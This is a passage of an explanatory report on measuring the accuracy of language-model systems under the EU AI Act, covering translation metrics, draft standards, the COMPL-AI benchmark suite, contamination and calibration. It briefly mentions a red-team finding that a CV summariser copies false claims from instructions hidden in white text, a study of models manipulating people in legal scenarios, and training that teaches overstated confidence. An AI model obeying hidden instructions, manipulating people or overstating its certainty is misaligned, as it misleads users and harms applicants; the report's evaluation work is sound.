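BERTScore replaces exact matching with similarity. A language model, originally Google's BERT, turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. The metric then works as follows:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every token in the output and every token in the reference. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.
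2. For each reference token, take its best match in the output. The average of these values is recall.
3. For each output token, take its best match in the reference. The average is precision.
4. Combine the two into F1.

BERTScore handles output B much better, since "erase" can match "delete" and "candidates" can match "applicants". But it still averages over tokens. Suppose each shared word in output A matches its counterpart at 0.97 and the best match for "not" is 0.6 (invented but plausible values). Recall is then 0.97, precision 0.94 and F1 about 0.96, so the reversal has almost no effect on the score. Raw BERTScores also tend to fall in a narrow, high range and change with the underlying model, so a customer could learn very little from a score of 0.96 alone.

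COMET, which the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020, learns from human judgements. A multilingual model turns the original text, the translation and a reference translation into one vector each. The draft lists two versions under separate headings. In the regression version, a small neural network learns to predict human raters' scores from these vectors and their differences and products. The ranking version learns from pairs of translations, one better than the other. Training moves the better one closer to the original and the reference than the worse one, and the metric converts distance into a score.

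COMET does not simply average over words, so it can learn to treat a stray "not" as a serious error. Whether it does depends on how often such errors occurred in the training ratings and how harshly the raters marked them. No formula gives its score for output A, and another version of the model could score it differently. COMET also needs the source text of a translation, which most questions to a chatbot don't have.

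### Reporting rules for BLEU

For BLEU, the working draft that Davenport quotes requires testers to specify:

- whether they used several references for each output, and how many;
- whether matching is case-sensitive;
- how they divided the texts into tokens, which must be the same for output and reference;
- any reduction of words to a base form, such as "deleted" to "delete", and the method;
- whether they replaced rare words with a common "unknown" token;
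- whether they ignored anything, such as punctuation or very common words;
- the maximum length of the n-grams, commonly 4;
- how they combined the results over a whole dataset.

These small details can change the result noticeably. If outputs A and B are treated as a dataset of two sentences, the average of their scores is 38.1 (a macro-average). Pooling the n-gram counts of both sentences before calculating BLEU (a micro-average) gives 43.4. Case-sensitive matching lowers that to 42.6, because "Within" no longer matches "within".

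The scores 38 and 43 fall on either side of 40, one of the draft's rough reference points for machine translation. People usually perceive text that scores above 40 as high quality, and usually do not perceive text that scores below 10 as a translation at all. Typical scores for news in well-resourced languages lie between 30 and 45. Languages with rich morphology, in which words take many forms, usually score lower for the same perceived quality. These figures describe how readers perceive translations, so they are neither a pass mark nor a guide to single sentences. A provider could follow every reporting rule and declare 43.4 for a dataset in which half the translated sentences reverse the meaning of the law.

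### Human ratings and error criteria

A person who reads output A will probably notice the "not". In the draft's simplest protocol, the mean opinion score, several people rate each output on a scale, usually from 1 to 5, and the tester averages the ratings. The other three protocols with their own headings are for sound, so they are of no use for a written summary. In the two rhyme tests, listeners say which of several similar words they heard. In the third protocol, MUSHRA, they rate versions of a recording against a hidden original.

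An average rating can hide a serious error. If three raters give an output a 5 for its fluent style and a fourth gives it a 1 because it reverses the duty, the mean is 4.0. A dull but correct sentence that gets four 4s has the same mean. Testers can partly avoid this problem by asking a narrower question or by having raters choose the better of two outputs, although choosing between outputs gives only a relative result.

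Raters also disagree, and their raw agreement rate can overstate their reliability because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two people each accept 90 of 100 summaries, and agree on 84 of the 100. If both accepted 90% at random, they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their judgements are therefore almost useless as a measure of accuracy. The draft has no separate heading for agreement between raters.

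Besides metrics and protocols, the draft includes what it calls multi-dimensional analysis criteria. Davenport notes that these cover both quality and error. Such schemes generally have raters judge qualities such as fluency and completeness separately, or mark each error with its type and severity. This seems the best place in the whole draft to deal with output A. A provider could define a reversed obligation as a critical error and declare how many critical errors occur per hundred summaries. A customer would understand that figure without knowing what an n-gram is. But someone still has to decide which errors are critical, and pay people to look for them. (The draft has no heading for automated judges, language models that mark the output of other models.)

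### The clauses nearest to a general-purpose model

Question answering has its own clause and can fall under several prototypes. If a system picks from fixed options, the task is categorisation and plain accuracy is enough. If it writes a free answer, the task is sequence generation. Many tests score short answers by the words they share with a reference. If the reference is "five years", the correct answer "5 years" and the wrong answer "two years" both get an F1 of 0.5.

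The draft also separates raw text generation from constrained text generation. Going by the names, the first covers text written with few restrictions, and the second covers text that must meet set conditions, such as a length or a list of required terms. A job advert that must mention the salary would be constrained, and a program can check part of it. Raw generation has no natural reference text, so human ratings and error criteria suit it better than BLEU or ROUGE.

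The draft gives each of these three tasks about two pages, and summarisation about one. Speaker recognition and coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing) get about four each. These differences may simply reflect how much settled practice there is to write down. Under "questions and dialogues", the draft covers question answering and the generation of multimedia content from prompts, but has no separate entry for holding a conversation. There is also no separate entry for an agent that carries out a job over many steps.

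Clause 9 covers systems with several components. The vision draft distinguishes component evaluation, which tests one module, from system evaluation, which tests the complete application. For example, an assistant might search a database of CVs and then answer a recruiter's question. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model answers correctly in 95% of those cases and 20% of the others, the whole system is right 87.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2). Component figures help the provider find the weak part, but Article 15 applies to the whole system, so the provider should declare the 87.5%. A firm that licenses its model from someone else can measure that figure without access to the model's internals.

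This works less well if one model reads the CV, extracts the facts, assesses them and writes the answer in a single step, because the tester has no intermediate results to examine. Prompting the model to write them out would help, but might change the final answer.

### No heading for calibration

Neither calibration nor semantic uncertainty, the spread of meanings across repeated answers, has a heading in the draft. A passage under question answering could still mention either, but a provider looking for a defined metric will not find one in the list of methods. There is a heading for entropy, alongside mutual information, which testers commonly use to compare groupings of documents. (Davenport's slides do use the word "calibration", but for the rough interpretation of BLEU scores.)

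Of the listed metrics, the detection cost function, commonly used for speaker recognition, comes closest to measuring calibration. It adds up the penalties for misses and false alarms. Testers can calculate it at the threshold the system uses and again at the threshold that would have been best in hindsight. The gap between the two results is a kind of calibration error. The draft lists no similar metric for text generation.

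The omission is odd because the vision draft gives a formula for expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. CEN therefore evidently regards calibration as part of evaluating accuracy, at least for images. The language draft may omit it because confidence is harder to define for free text. Davenport remarks that AI developers have generally not made their systems good at answering "don't know". That weakness makes a measure of confidence more useful.

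### Whether following the standard would help in law

The draft is unfinished and is not yet cited in the Official Journal, so it gives no presumption of conformity. It probably won't give one directly later.

The evidence about plans for the draft is mixed. ISS's *Artificial Intelligence* links the European version of ISO/IEC 23282 to the AI Act, but without the mark it uses for cited standards. In 2024, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 listed "Accuracy of NLP systems" in a presentation on its work for the Commission's request. But the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) includes a committee presentation from September 2025 that lists datasets, bias and computer vision as subjects of supplementary standards. That list omits language, though it is not exhaustive. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists the draft only under international work.

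The table of contents in the German edition of the draft lists no annexes, so it lacks the Annex Z that a harmonised standard needs. The committee could add one later, but the text that went out for comment doesn't seem ready to provide a presumption of conformity by itself.

An indirect role seems more likely. A standard can contain "normative references", which turn parts of another document into its own requirements. The vision draft does this with ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification for measuring classification. If the general accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, refers to ISO/IEC 23282 in the same way, a provider of a language system might have to follow both to get the presumption. Nobody outside the committee can check whether it does. Britain's standards body, BSI, describes a planned overview of which standards support which Commission requests, and that should settle the matter.

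Until then, a provider can use the draft as a respectable source for the written explanation of its metrics that Annex IV requires.

### A planned specification for prompt-based systems

ISO and IEC have also begun a document much closer to chatbots, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which will cover the quality assessment of "prompt-based text-to-text" systems that use generative AI. According to the proposal in BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, the output of such systems is less bounded and predictable than that of other AI, and current assessment methods are fragmented. ISO lists the document as an approved work item, which is an early stage. As a technical specification, it will not have the status of a full international standard.

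Its main addition would be red teaming, in which people or models write prompts designed to make a system fail. The proposal limits this to attacks through prompts, so tampering with the training data, for example, is out of scope. It would rely on ISO/IEC 23282 for benchmarks and other evaluation methods. It will describe what an assessment has to cover, but will not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts.

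Red teaming does not produce an accuracy level. If testers make a CV summariser fail on 12 of 200 hostile prompts, its error rate is not 6%, because they chose the prompts to cause failures. The results are useful for the part of the declaration that covers known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A red team might discover that the summariser copies false claims when an applicant hides instructions in white text.

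### Is a list of tasks the right approach?

Aufrant (2022) argues that the lack of standards for evaluation, data and tasks in language processing harms research, industry and regulation, and that informal good practice is not enough. The BLEU example supports this, since two testers can get scores of 38 and 43 from the same two sentences. A rule that makes testers state their settings is clearly worth having, because an authority could then repeat the provider's calculation, and the provider could not quietly switch to whichever setting gives its product the best score. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) also suggests that task-specific standards could address some of what the Act leaves open about accuracy.

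The draft would probably do more to make test results repeatable than to make them comparable across providers. It has a clause on requirements for test data but no heading for a common test set, and all its requirements on data and computing resources fit on one page. If one provider tests on tidy CVs from graduates and another on scanned CVs from warehouse workers, both can follow the standard and their scores will still not be comparable.

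A harder problem is that a general-purpose model has no closed list of tasks. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee responsible for the draft, presented its approach as "NLP tasks as the foundation" in *Natural Language Processing* (2024). That approach suits a translation tool, but users of a general-purpose assistant constantly think up tasks that no catalogue contains, or combine several in one prompt. The method can still work for a high-risk system if the provider defines the intended purpose narrowly enough to list its tasks. For a model marketed for almost any use, a table of task scores would cover only the uses that someone thought to test.

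Davenport's warning about teaching to the test applies here. He notes that language exams use "unseen translations", because pupils could otherwise memorise the answers. A standard could likewise fix the test method while the questions change each time. This would be difficult if the provider did its own testing, because it would have to keep the questions from its developers and write new ones whenever an old set entered the training data.

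## COMPL-AI: a benchmark suite derived from the AI Act

The committees are still deciding how a provider should choose a metric, but providers can already use COMPL-AI, a free, open-source suite of benchmarks for language models that researchers derived from the Act. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking them. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI released the suite in October 2024. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) present the suite as the first technical interpretation of the Act for language models. They add that it is not official auditing software and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding.

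### From article to score

The suite starts from six ethical principles in Recital 27 of the Act, such as transparency, and sorts the Act's articles under them. Guldimann and colleagues then restate the articles as 18 "technical requirements" in terms AI researchers already use. Twelve of the requirements have benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. A requirement's score is the plain average of its benchmarks, a principle's score is the average of its requirements, and the overall score is the average of the principles.

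Two requirements show the whole chain, here with the scores of Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta:

| Step | Capability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 13(3)(b), 51, 53(1) | 15(1), 15(4), 55(1)(a) |
| Ethical principle | Transparency | Technical robustness and safety |
| Technical requirement | Capabilities, performance and limitations | Robustness and predictability |
| Benchmarks | 5 | 5 |
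| Score | 0.73 | 0.77 |

(The paper cites Article 15(3) for resilience to errors, which is 15(4) in the published Act.)

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Guldimann and colleagues derive one requirement for robustness from it and another for cybersecurity, but none for accuracy. They put accuracy under transparency, because Article 13 requires providers to tell customers the level of accuracy. The suite can therefore supply a number to disclose, but it does not test whether that number is appropriate.

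### Capability: four multiple-choice tests and one of programming

The capability score combines these benchmarks:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including medicine and law, with four options each.
- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) has school science questions, also with four options.
- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday description.
- TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions. The suite uses a multiple-choice version in which several options can be right.
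- HumanEval has 164 programming problems. The model writes ten solutions to each, and the score is the share that pass all the tests for the problem.

On the first four benchmarks, the software takes the option to which an open model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer. Only HumanEval tests written output, in the form of code that a computer can run.

| Benchmark | Llama 3-70B | Llama 3-8B | Mistral-7B |
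|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| ARC | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| HellaSwag | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| HumanEval | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The two small models tie, although Mistral-7B is much better at avoiding misconceptions and the other is much better at programming. Programming ability matters little in a recruitment tool, and without HumanEval, which tests it, Mistral-7B would lead 0.69 to 0.65.

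Missing results also change the average. COMPL-AI takes its figures for two closed models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, from technical reports and public evaluations, and has none for TruthfulQA. Their averages of 0.89 and 0.91 therefore cover only four benchmarks. Llama 3-70B's average would rise from 0.73 to 0.76 if TruthfulQA were left out for it too.

### Robustness: five tests of consistency

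The robustness score averages five quite different things:

1. **MMLU robustness.** The tester takes 500 MMLU questions and alters them in ten ways, such as typos, dialect and synonyms, without changing their meaning. The score is min(1, accuracy on altered questions / accuracy on the originals). A model that falls from 80% to 76% gets 0.95.
2. **BoolQ contrast set.** The model sees a passage, a yes/no question with its correct answer, and a slightly altered question whose answer is the opposite. The score is the share of altered questions it gets right.
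3. **IMDB contrast set.** This works in much the same way with slightly edited texts, where the edit reverses the sentiment.
4. **Monotonicity checks.** The model forecasts a quantity that cannot fall, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest, for five future dates. The tester calculates the rank correlation ρ between forecasts and dates, which is 1 if the forecasts rise throughout and −1 if they fall throughout. The score is (1 + ρ)/2. If the model swaps two neighbouring forecasts, ρ is 0.9 and the score 0.95.
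5. **Self-check consistency.** The model describes a topic. The software reduces each sentence to its subject, predicate and object, has the model rewrite the sentence from those, and asks ChatGPT whether the two versions contradict each other. (The paper gives the score as the percentage of contradictions, but since higher is better throughout, it must be the percentage without any.)

| Benchmark | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral-7B |
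|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU robustness | 1.00 | – | 0.98 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 0.87 | – | 0.28 |
| IMDB contrast set | 0.985 | – | 0.12 |
| Monotonicity checks | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Self-check consistency | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

Nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent lead over Claude 3 Opus in robustness comes from three tests that were not run on Claude. On the two tests run on both models, GPT-4 Turbo averages about 0.83 and Claude about 0.82.

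Random guessing would score close to 1 on MMLU robustness, because a guesser does equally badly on the original and the altered questions, and about 0.5 on each of the next three tests. Its average over the first four would be roughly 0.62. Mistral-7B (0.49), Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B all score lower. These models are presumably no worse than a random guesser, but on BoolQ, at least, they probably repeat the answer they have just seen, which is always wrong in this test. A program that always gave the opposite answer would score 1 on BoolQ, but a customer who reads "robustness 0.53" could not tell any of this from the score.

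Of the ten benchmarks behind the two requirements, only self-check consistency scores ordinary prose. It checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model that repeats the same falsehood passes. The suite mostly avoids the problem of scoring free text by using questions that don't require it.

### The 2024 results

Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 benchmarks on each of twelve models, nine open and three closed. All twelve are now well out of date, so the figures are useful mainly as evidence about the method.

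| Requirement | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Copyright | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Capability | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Robustness | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Disclosing that it is an AI | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Resilience to cyberattack | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.63 |

All the models did well at avoiding toxic text, which the researchers attribute to the safety training of chatbots. Small models were much less robust than large ones. Strong capability did not guarantee good scores in other areas. Qwen1.5-72B had one of the better capability scores among the open models but the worst score for fairness.

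No model scored above 0.63 for fairness, and here too the average hides large differences between tests. Mistral-7B's 0.51 is the average of 1.00 on an income test and 0.02 on a film test. In the income test, the model guesses from personal details whether someone has a high income, and the score drops if men and women get different results. A model that put everybody in the same income class would score 1.00. In the film test, the model recommends films, and the score drops if the list changes when the user mentions, say, a religion.

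The overall score depends on whether the five principles or the individual requirements are weighted equally. GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.84 with the first method and 0.81 with the second. The choice can also change the order of models. Yi-34B scores higher than Mixtral-8x7B with the first method (0.75 to 0.74) but lower with the second (0.68 to 0.69).

Several requirements produced no usable measurement:

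- Explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results) have no benchmark. The researchers found no adequate tools for the first and no clear technical definition of the second.
- The tests of training data need the data, which no maker had released.
- Every model scored 0 on traceability, since none came with a watermark that would identify its text.
- Every model scored 1 on privacy. The test looks for memorised email addresses without knowing which ones were in the training data, and the researchers themselves call such tests largely ineffective.
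- For interpretability, the suite measures only calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its error rate.

The constant 0 and the constant 1 both enter the overall score.

The researchers conclude that no model they examined complies with the Act, and that nobody could currently build a high-risk system on one. They base this on the makers' failure to disclose information about training, not on the scores, which they say they cannot turn into findings of compliance until official standards exist. LatticeFlow AI, which helps companies assess their readiness for the Act, later ran the suite on two small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and found that they ranked lowest on its leaderboard for cybersecurity. INSAIT was less careful than the researchers and announced these results as "serious compliance gaps".

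### Scores for models, duties for systems

Article 15 applies to a high-risk system with an intended purpose, but COMPL-AI tests a model without a surrounding system or an intended purpose. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the other components, so they tested the model "to the best possible extent" against requirements that concern the system. They justify this by arguing that models become parts of high-risk systems, whose requirements then apply to the whole. They also label each requirement by the kind of model or system it concerns, so that users can find the ones that apply to them.

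This is a fair defence of testing models, but a model's result isn't the accuracy level of a system built on it. A recruitment tool may do better than its model because it looks up facts in a database, or worse because it cuts long CVs in half. A firm could reasonably use COMPL-AI to choose between two models before it builds anything, but it would still have to measure the finished product on CVs.

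The researchers defend the plain averages on the ground that the Act never ranks its requirements. That reasoning may hold between requirements such as privacy and cybersecurity, but it is harder to accept within accuracy, because the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose. An error in employment law lowers an MMLU score as much as an error in astronomy, even though only the employment law error can lose an applicant a job.

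Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They chose breadth over depth, so each requirement has only a few benchmarks, and the suite inherits the faults of the existing benchmarks it uses. They call for more research on both and present the suite as a proof of concept.

### Saturation and leaked questions as legal problems

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation matters legally because Recital 74 ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the state of the art. Suppose leading models score between 97% and 99% on a test. A model at 97% will look about as good as the best one, although it makes three times as many errors. The difference may be much larger on harder tasks that the test leaves out.

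Contamination is a worse problem, because most benchmarks are public and their questions end up in the text that models learn from. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a comparison of existing benchmarks with the code of practice for general-purpose models, argues that evaluation then measures memorisation instead of reasoning. If a model has memorised 300 of a test's 1,000 questions and can answer 70% of questions it hasn't seen, it will get 790 right and score 79%. Article 13 requires the provider to state the level of accuracy that the customer can expect, which is 70%, so a declaration of 79% would be wrong even though the provider had calculated the score correctly.

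A firm that licenses its model from a provider will find it hard to tell whether test questions were in the training data, because the documentation it receives is unlikely to list every one. The safest course is to test the model on new, private material, such as documents written after it was trained.

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have responded by replacing many of the benchmarks in *COMPL-AI*, which listed 27 as of March 2026. The harder MMLU-Pro has replaced MMLU, and HellaSwag and HumanEval are gone. The capability group now has nine benchmarks, including competition mathematics, repairs to real software and a multilingual test of regional knowledge. The robustness group keeps its five tests, with MMLU-Pro in place of MMLU. The list has no benchmarks for privacy, copyright or watermarks. TruthfulQA has moved to a new group called "societal alignment", which also includes SimpleQA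 Verified, a test of short written answers to factual questions. SimpleQA Verified is arguably the closest the suite comes to testing whether statements are true, but it does not count towards the capability score.

New benchmarks age quickly too. One of the nine is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

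Replacing tests makes it harder to show compliance with Article 15, which requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. In the second version of COMPL-AI, models write out their answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas the first version often read off probabilities. Its makers warn against comparing scores from the two versions, even on the same benchmark. A provider that declared a score from the first version therefore cannot use the second to show that its system is still as accurate. It would need to run the old and new tests side by side for a while, or keep a private test that never changes.

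### Which models, and which later suites

Anyone can run the suite on a current model, through its maker's interface or on their own machines. LatticeFlow's public leaderboard, *compl-ai-board*, gained results for Google's Gemini in November 2024, but as of September 2025 nobody had changed LatticeFlow's result files since December 2024.

The French bank BNP Paribas has built a dashboard, based on COMPL-AI's requirements, for staff who approve new systems but do not program. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, tried it on four small open models. All four scored exactly 1.000 for robustness, including Mistral 7B, the least robust model in the 2024 evaluation. The bank's set-up did not provide the probabilities that the proper test needs, so the software ran a simpler substitute that gave every model the same result.

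The dashboard marks the substitute in its detailed view but not in the headline gauge, although robustness makes up a fifth of the gauge's weight. Llama 3.1 8B gets 66.4 out of 100, and would get 58.0 without the robustness score. The researchers make clear that the bands for good and bad results are the bank's own policy. In their user study, ten people answered 42 of 60 questions about an evaluation correctly with the dashboard and 27 with the raw files. They did worse with the dashboard only on questions about how much the evaluation had covered.

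Other recent suites cite the Act but test something else. The Dutch non-profit Aithos put models into ten scenarios where they could break the AI Act or data protection law, for instance by manipulating people. *Top AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Finds* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in 54% of cases. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* grades 17 models on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and avoiding harm, and marks its scores as preliminary. A provider could not use either result as the accuracy level of a CV summariser.

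### The Commission's work on benchmarks

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step", according to The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations*. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks under Article 15(2), but its welcome does not make the suite an official test.

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, reviewed about 110 studies of what goes wrong with benchmarks. The Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises nine problems, among them that many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to, and that some never define what they claim to measure. Before anyone relies on a benchmark, the researchers want clear documentation, defined tasks and metrics, real-world content, protection against gaming and contamination, and an evaluation of errors alongside performance. COMPL-AI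 does well on documentation but much less well on real-world content, and its averages treat all errors alike.

Most of the Commission's other published work on evaluation concerns general-purpose models under Chapter V. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) released six outside studies on how to classify such models and assess their capabilities and risks. One of them, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, also held a workshop on who should be allowed to carry out external evaluations of the most capable models. This work may eventually produce methods that providers of high-risk systems can use. As of September 2025, the Joint Research Centre still described helping to assess which benchmarks people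 can trust as a task for policymakers "going forward".

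## Calibration: does stated confidence match the error rate?

A benchmark score gives the share of errors over a whole test, but a recruiter reading one CV summary would rather know how likely that summary is to be wrong. A system can attach a confidence value to each output, as AESIA's guide recommends, but the value helps only if it is reliable.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. For a classifier, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration like this:

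P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The vertical bar means "given that". Testers cannot check this exactly, because a test has a limited number of answers and few of them share the same confidence. They therefore group the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. A plot of accuracy against confidence is called a reliability diagram, and the points for a perfectly calibrated system fall on the diagonal.

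### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, needs no bins. It takes the squared error of each answer's confidence:

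Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. System A distinguishes between answers, while system B always gives 70%:

| | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 90% confidence | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
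| A, at 60% confidence | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 |
| B, at 70% confidence | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0 |

A's ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, and B's is 0, a perfect score. But B's confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Although A is somewhat overconfident, its confidence shows a user which half of its answers to check first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the general rule that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always produces an ECE of zero.

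The Brier score ranks the two systems correctly, but only by a small margin. A gets (40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.205, and B gets (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.210. The Brier score is also a "proper" scoring rule, meaning a system gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. But it mixes calibration with accuracy, so the score alone does not show which is at fault.

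ECE also depends on the bins. If 35 of A's answers at 60% had been right instead of 30, A would be underconfident by 0.10 in that bin and overconfident by 0.10 in the other, giving an ECE of 0.10. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be 0. A provider that declares an ECE should therefore state the bins and, ideally, publish the reliability diagram. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 for A in the table.

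### What changes with free text

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the product of the token probabilities in its answer, but that product reflects how likely the wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be true.

Suppose an assistant is asked how long a firm keeps rejected applicants' data, and the right answer is six months. The model gives a probability of 0.35 to "six months", 0.30 to "half a year", 0.25 to "up to six months" and 0.10 to "two years". It puts 90% on the right meaning, but its most likely wording has a probability of only 0.35. Longer answers get even lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1. Averaging per token reduces the effect of length, but the resulting figure has much the same weakness as perplexity.

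*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, with models that reason in writing before they answer. If the reasoning already contains "the answer should be C", the token "C" is nearly certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues also couldn't get usable token probabilities for OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's models, and a firm that licenses a closed model may well be unable to get them either.

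Measuring calibration also requires deciding which answers are correct, which takes a judge when the answers are free text. An unreliable judge can hide miscalibration. Suppose a system states 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time, and an automated judge wrongly accepts half of the incorrect answers. The measured accuracy is then 90%, and the system looks perfectly calibrated. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

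If one false statement makes a whole summary count as wrong, the confidence value has to express how likely it is that every statement in the summary is true. A calibrated system would rarely be very confident of that for a long summary.

### Three substitutes for token probabilities

**The probability that the answer is true.** Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model first writes an answer. In a second prompt, the researchers ask it whether that answer is true, and they use the probability of the token "True" as its confidence, P(True). This turns free text back into a question with two options, so the wording matters much less. The results improved when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability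 that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. These predictions worked on familiar kinds of task but were less well calibrated on new ones. P(True) still requires token probabilities, though only for one word. And since the same model writes and checks the answer, a misconception can easily lead it to write a false answer and then judge it true.

**Confidence in words or figures.** The tester asks the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100. This works with any model and takes one run, which probably explains its popularity. However, the model generates the figure as text, and the wording of the prompt can influence it. Models also tend to round, as people do. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence values from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models.

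**Agreement between samples.** The tester asks the same question several times and counts how often the same answer comes back. If eight of ten samples say that an applicant studied nursing, the confidence is 80%. The method takes ten runs instead of one, and it needs a rule, such as the one used in semantic entropy, for deciding when two wordings mean the same thing. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood will repeat it every time, so its measured confidence will be 100%.

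None of these values is guaranteed to be calibrated, so a provider that wants to display one has to compare it with marked answers from the task in question.

### Results from 2017 to 2023

Much of the modern interest in calibration goes back to Guo and colleagues, who were surprised to find that the more accurate neural networks of 2017 were worse calibrated than older ones. They compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on classifying images into 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation (limits on how closely a network can fit its training data) were all associated with worse calibration.

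Their remedy, temperature scaling, is still in use. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence but leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the temperature using separate data with known answers. Later work qualified both findings. According to *VOLTA* (2026), a 2021 study found newer image models that were both accurate and well calibrated, and a 2019 study found that methods such as temperature scaling left models less well calibrated than developers had reported.

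In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, provided the questions came in the right format. OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4, also on multiple-choice questions, showed that the model was well calibrated after pretraining, in which it learned to predict text, but lost much of its calibration in the reinforcement learning that followed.

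In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint the charts and offer an explanation. Pretraining penalises probabilities that don't match the data. If scaling all the high probabilities up or down by the same factor would reduce the penalty, training can still improve the model that way. The reinforcement learning that follows optimises for other goals. Michael and colleagues add that if human raters prefer answers that sound sure, this later training may teach a model to overstate its confidence.

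### Measurements from 2026

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and registered their analysis plan in advance. The six question sets included science trivia, reading comprehension, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and one that asked the models to rate ready-made answers, about half of them false. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

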